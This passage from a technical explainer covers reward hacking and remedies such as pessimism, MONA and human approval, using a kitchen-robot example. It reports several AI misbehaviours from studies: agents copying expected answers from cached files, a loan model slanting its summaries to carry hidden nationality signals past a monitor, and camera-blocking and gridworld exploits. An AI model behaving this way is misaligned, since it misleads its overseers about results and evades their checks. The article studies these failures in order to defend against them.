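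| Fewer proposals or revisions | Selection of the luckiest error | Misses some good but rare steps |
| Fresh data for the critic | States that μ seldom reached | New attempts in every round |
| Held-out true outcomes | Scores that rise while success falls | Attempts set aside for testing |

A pessimistic system subtracts a margin from each score, or equivalently raises the threshold. With the 15 equally good steps, a threshold of 0.27 would reduce the chance of a false improvement from 93% to 5%. With the same errors, opening the cupboard (0.39) would still pass 88% of the time, but finding a sponge (0.09) would pass only 4% of the time. A fixed margin would not stop the sponge under the glasses, so the margin has to be larger for unfamiliar steps. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that pessimistic scoring kept improving language-model answers as N grew, whereas ordinary best-of-N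 improved and then declined. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, however, best-of-N selection collapsed even though the critic combined its estimates pessimistically.

Averaging five critics with independent errors would cut the best false score from 0.17 to 0.08. If all five shared half the variance of each error, the score would fall only to 0.13. Critics trained on the same recordings are likely to share their worst mistakes, such as overrating the sponge under the glasses. In Choudhury's experiments, several critics' scores rose together while success fell. Aouad and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

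Staying close to μ limits how much probability a rare step can gain. In the example with the glasses, exponential weighting with β = 0.2 chooses the glasses 6% of the time and has an expected Q of 0.66, compared with 0.72 for the best of 16 proposals and 0.07 for the best of 256. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the strict choice among 75 candidates with a moderately random one, safe completion rose under three kinds of simulator error, from 48.7% to 53.0%, from 47.8% to 52.2%, and from 44.5% to 45.8%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, and the best amount of randomness depended on the kind of simulator error. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty was no better than stopping training early, because it gave the same gold score at any given divergence. *RAGEN-2* shows that such a penalty can also do harm on tasks where the rewards carry no information.

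Generating fewer proposals takes less time and may hurt performance very little. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, eight candidates did nearly as well as 32, and took 1.5 times as long as a single candidate rather than 3.5 times. In *Adjoint Guidance Flow*, four candidates were enough for every task that best-of-N could solve at all. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, true reward has at most one peak as the number of candidates, N, grows, and gives a method for finding that peak. The method needs a sample of true rewards, so it can't replace measuring real outcomes.

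Fresh data are the most direct remedy for unfamiliar states. When the planner tries an overrated step and fails, the next critic can learn from the failure. Fifty attempts at steps the planner now prefers may be more useful than thousands of old recordings. Aouad and colleagues' discouraging formula doesn't apply here, since it assumes the developer chose the comparisons in advance. Underrated steps are harder to correct, because the planner avoids them and so the new data don't include them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, also warn that a policy and its evaluator can settle on shared blind spots when they adapt to each other.

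Held-out outcomes are the only defence in the table that measures success directly. They can also improve training. Cheng and colleagues gave their model correct answers for 10% of the problems and process scores for all of them. Average accuracy reached 53.3%, compared with 49.3% using process scores alone, and the late collapse disappeared. Two other models gained two or three points. Training with summed scores still collapsed at step 25, even with the correct answers.

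A developer needs about 200 attempts with each version of the planner to have a good chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 82% to 70%. Choosing the version with the best test results also repeats the selection problem. If 15 versions all have a true success rate of 75% and the developer tests each on 100 separate tasks, the one with the highest score will appear to succeed about 82% of the time. A second set of tasks, used only once, would show that it is no better than the rest.

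## What happens when the reward or the feedback loop is wrong?

Even a perfect critic can mislead a planner if the reward leaves out something people want. Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 if its camera shows a dry floor at the end of the attempt, and 0 otherwise. The robot can wipe up the spill or pull a rug over it. Pulling the rug over the spill earns the reward almost every time, so its true Q is 0.97, compared with 0.9 for opening the sink cupboard. A perfect critic therefore gives that step the highest advantage, about 0.46.

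Most defences against a faulty critic don't help here, because the critic predicts the reward correctly. Several critics would give similar scores, fresh attempts would earn the predicted reward, and a held-out test using the same camera would count every hidden spill as a success. Staying close to μ only slows the problem down. If μ generates the rug plan 1% of the time, exponential weighting with β = 0.2 raises that to 6%, and β = 0.05 raises it to 29%. Each further round of training with a new critic would raise it again.

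In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues classify hacks by what they exploit. The mildest ones exaggerate surface features that tend to score well, such as length or flattery. The most serious ones interfere with the tests, logs or cameras that developers use to check results. The rug is one of these because it changes what the camera shows without drying anything.

### Can a system hack its reward without any training?

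A planner with frozen weights can also learn to hide spills if its prompt includes the results of its earlier actions. For example, if the prompt records that the floor looked dry after the planner covered a spill with a rug but wet after a slow attempt at wiping, the planner can prefer the rug next time. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by another group in which a language model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers. The tweets became more engaging but also more toxic, because the feedback measured only engagement.

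In their own experiment, Pan, He and colleagues found that the main target can go wrong too. They started with 23 college application essays written by people and used the same model as both author and judge. The judge gave written feedback and scores from 1 to 10 based on a rubric, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. For each essay, three human annotators with a background in the humanities scored every version using the same rubric.

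With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. A second copy of the judge, which saw each essay without the conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. The model could therefore judge the essays reasonably well, but not after reading the earlier rounds. The human and judge scores both kept rising on only one part of the rubric, grammar and punctuation.

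The gap was clearest when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with 23 essays per setting, the test could easily have missed a smaller gap. Giving the judge a different context is a simple precaution either way. It seems relevant to planners such as Natural Language Actor-Critic, which uses one language model to propose, criticise and revise each step.

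With GPT-4, the gap was smaller and human scores were rising by the end, which suggests stronger models are less prone to the problem. Both models are now obsolete, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human raters on current ones. The closest recent evidence comes from production systems. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt revision that made one such system use the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that passed the judge's test rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

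*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that self-improving agents found cached result files in their working directory and copied the expected answers from them. On six test suites, the runs that did this all scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. These are case reports, so they show that such hacks happen in practice but not how often.

### How do language-model agents behave when the reward is wrong?

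Some of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, have both a reward that the agent receives and a hidden score for what the designer wanted, so the gap between the two can be measured directly. In one, the agent should water tomato plants but can use a bucket to make all of them look watered. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the environments to text and tested language models on them without describing the goals or the rewards.

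| Environment | Agent | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato Watering | GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Absent Supervisor | GPT-5-mini | 28.1 | 13.4 |
| Boat Race | GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Boat Race | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Boat Race | Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion parameters), after training | about 22 | about 0 |

In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over a single arrow. Çağatan and Zhao call this an exploit, but it earned less than half the observed reward of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which completed laps. Before any training, stepping back and forth looks more like poor play than a successful hack.

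Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four small models on the observed reward. The two larger models learned to earn an observed reward of about 22 from the loop, nearly as much as the other model earned from laps, but their hidden scores were near zero.

Çağatan and Zhao then tried several standard fixes in one or more of the environments. Finer credit for individual steps, a longer record of past moves and a small bonus for varied output made no difference. A prompt encouraging exploration only delayed the unsafe shortcut in Absent Supervisor, and a larger bonus for variety made the output incoherent. They attribute these failures to the models finding a rewarding shortcut at once and never trying the intended behaviour, which left nothing better to reinforce. The Boat Race figures suggest a further problem. If laps earn barely more than the loop, even a model that discovered laps would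 gain little reward by switching.

Training on an imperfect reward can still improve the true result. In the Absent Supervisor environment, the observed reward penalizes a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score always penalizes it. After training, the 14-billion-parameter model's observed reward rose to about 40 and its hidden score to about 25, both from near the bottom of the scale. The paper's broader claim that training fails to improve hidden performance fits its smaller models better.

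An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a test of whether agents accept being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41, about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it walked into the interruption tile because it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect.

### Are hacks easier to see in a prompt than in weights?

One way to find out whether a robot has learned to hide spills is to read its planner's reasoning, but a trained model can pull a rug over a spill without writing down why. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared training the model's weights with leaving them alone and improving its instructions.

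GEPA is a prompt optimiser. A language model attempts some tasks using a set of instructions, and a stronger model reads the attempts and their rewards, then rewrites the instructions. If the new version gets a higher reward on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on other tasks and adds it to a pool. GEPA then picks the next version to revise from that pool.

Biddulph and Carroll chose three tasks with faulty rewards. In the first, half of the multiple-choice questions contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and following the hint earned the reward. The second rewarded agreeing with a user's delusion, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. The third asked for a chain of words and honest criticism of it, but the grader also read the criticism, so admitting a flaw could lower the score.

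They then measured how often the optimised prompt mentioned the hack when the model had used it, and did the same for the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. Among models that hacked often, the prompts mentioned the hack more consistently and in more detail than the reasoning, which tended to mention it only in passing, if at all.

A developer can also edit a prompt. When Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions that described the hack, hacking fell and true performance rose. In the kitchen example, the developer would find and delete a line about covering spills, which is much easier than removing the habit from the model's weights.

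The comparison favours prompts in a few ways. Biddulph and Carroll chose hacks simple enough not to need written reasoning, since complicated ones tend to show up in the reasoning anyway. In most runs, they told the optimiser to look for hacks, though another test suggests that prompts were easier to monitor even without that instruction. The model that edited the prompts knew which hack to remove. They also tested only one executor, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in two of the three tasks no prompt fully matched the reward reached through training.

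Instructions that people can read can also have unexpected effects. Wahi points out that a one-line change to a prompt can alter behaviour a great deal while a long addition does almost nothing, so reading a prompt can't replace testing it. In rare cases, Biddulph and Carroll's prompts led to hacking without describing it.

### Why do long horizons make a wrong reward worse?

Pulling a rug over a spill is easy to recognise, but a value function can also give a high value to a harmless-looking step because of a reward that comes much later. Suppose the robot moves a bin, which happens to block the camera's view of the spill, and then declares the task finished. Moving the bin earns nothing by itself, but the reward follows, so the critic correctly gives the move a Q close to 1. Someone reading the plan would think the robot was tidying up.

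Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, because it takes at least two steps that are each necessary but not sufficient. They argue that it will become harder to detect as agents find strategies that people don't understand. Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes the source of the planner's foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA choose a step to maximise, respectively:

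r(s,a) + γV(s′)

r(s,a) + approval(s,a)

The value function V is learned from what happened after similar steps. In MONA, the approval is an overseer's judgment of how useful the step will be, and it must not depend on the observed consequences. Training then treats each step as a separate task, so rewards from later steps don't count toward earlier ones. The robot therefore gains nothing by moving the bin unless the overseer thinks that doing so helps to clean up a spill.

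### A loan officer that hid the applicant's nationality

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first summarised invented loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each application from its summary alone. A second model read each summary and penalised any reference to nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the data so that cheating would earn a higher reward. The correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time, but it always matched their nationality, with Welsh applicants accepted and English ones rejected. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one. The best honest strategy therefore averaged 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a model with access to the nationality could average 1.

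Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average reward above 0.4 with almost no penalties. The model had learned to slant its summaries based on the applicant's nationality. It described a Welsh woman's finances favourably, but when Farquhar and colleagues changed only her nationality to English, it called the same thin margin a cause for concern. The decision in the second step was then based on the summary's tone. Changing the nationality on other applications caused a large drop in reward, which confirmed that the decisions depended on nationality.

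A value function would encourage the model to encode nationality in its summary, because a perfectly coded summary leads to a reward of 1, while a neutral one leads to an average of 0.4. MONA trained the summary only on the penalty for mentioning nationality, so a coded summary earned no more than a neutral one. The model's average reward settled at about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

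The penalty did not drive the ordinary model to use a code. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still slanted its summaries instead. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

### What counts as approval?

The reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, had it make the decision, and used the result as the approval. The trained model soon learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen model's decision.

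By this standard, most of the critics in the earlier sections would not qualify as approval, because they learn from the results of the planner's own attempts and so would largely recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. A score such as DGAP's, which measures similarity to an expert's action, comes closer. Such scores don't learn from what happened to the agent, which is a weakness when they are used to estimate Q but an advantage here.

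If the approval in MONA equals an expert's value function, one round of improvement is guaranteed to produce a planner that does at least as well as the expert, as measured by the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning repeats that improvement many times, which creates more chances to find better plans and more effective ways to exploit the reward.

### What does MONA cost?

The planner can only learn foresight that the overseer has. Suppose the robot has often found a sponge in the sink cupboard, but the overseer doesn't know this and rates looking there at 0.3. The robot would choose "find a sponge" instead, for a Q of 0.6 rather than 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move in Go that expert players first took for a mistake and that no human overseer would have approved.

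Farquhar and colleagues show the trade-off more clearly in another experiment, Camera Dropbox, a small grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can then push in both and score twice. When they let rewards flow back over more steps, the agent was more likely to block the camera. When they made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Even with fairly noisy approval, though, the agent did the task properly over a range of horizons.

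MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. The robot still has an incentive to pull the rug if the reward for a dry-looking floor arrives immediately afterwards, and an overseer who checks only the camera may also approve. Farquhar and colleagues suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose hacks were mostly detectable and did limited damage.

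Later tests have added little so far. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the original released data, without an independent rerun, to confirm that agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of attempts and MONA agents in none. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. It had trained for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents had trained for about a million. An agent with so little skill at pushing boxes has little opportunity to hack, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether learned approval is safe.

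### How well do other remedies work?

A developer who anticipates the rug plan can subtract a penalty for moving furniture. A penalty of 0.05 isn't enough, because the rug plan still scores 0.92 and the cupboard plan scores 0.9. A penalty of 0.2 would be enough, but might also stop the robot from moving a chair that stands in the puddle. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) argues that the rule for combining scores, such as adding them, can itself push a model towards whichever secondary behaviour is easiest to increase.

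A separate constraint avoids this trade-off. The system could refuse any plan that leaves liquid under an object, however high its score, just as it refuses steps below a threshold. Farquhar and colleagues agree that limiting an agent to low-risk actions is sensible, but note that there are usually many ways to do something in the real world. For example, a rule against leaving liquid under a rug would not rule out a plan that uses a bin instead.

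Independent checks on the outcome don't require the developer to predict how the model will exploit the reward. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained on its own judgments of its answers to school mathematics problems. In three of five runs, the share of answers it accepted rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while the share that were correct stayed near 24%. A different model also judged the answers in two of those three runs, and it too accepted wrong answers increasingly often.

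The alternative was a verifier that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and then compared the two. This removed the incentive to persuade the judge and kept the reward accurate, with the number of answers passed staying within one of the number actually correct. But the model didn't clearly improve, with final accuracies of 21%, 23% and 26% after starting at 24%.

In the kitchen, a person could look under the rug after a random sample of attempts. If the robot hides the spill 30% of the time, ten inspections have a 97% chance of catching it. If it hides the spill 1% of the time, the chance is only about 10%. The agent must also have no access to the check, unlike the agents that found their expected answers in a cached file. The check itself needs testing too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a judge that agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories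 used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

When a check finds a problem, a developer can use the result to repair the reward rather than add the check to it, and can keep some checks entirely out of training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect monitor favours the hacks it misses, and compare this to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

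Requiring a person to approve irreversible steps limits the damage when other safeguards fail. It takes far less attention than approving every step, because most steps in a plan, such as opening a cupboard or reading a web page, do no lasting harm. The system could pause only before it sends money, deletes a file or throws something away. The developer should supply the list of such steps, because a planner that gets more reward by not pausing could learn to treat an irreversible step as reversible.

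The person approving needs evidence from the environment as well as the planner's explanation, because a planner trained on approval can learn to write convincing requests, much as the essays came to suit their judge. Approving steps one at a time can also miss a plan whose steps are harmful only in combination. Nor does it address the rug, which the robot could pull back at any time.
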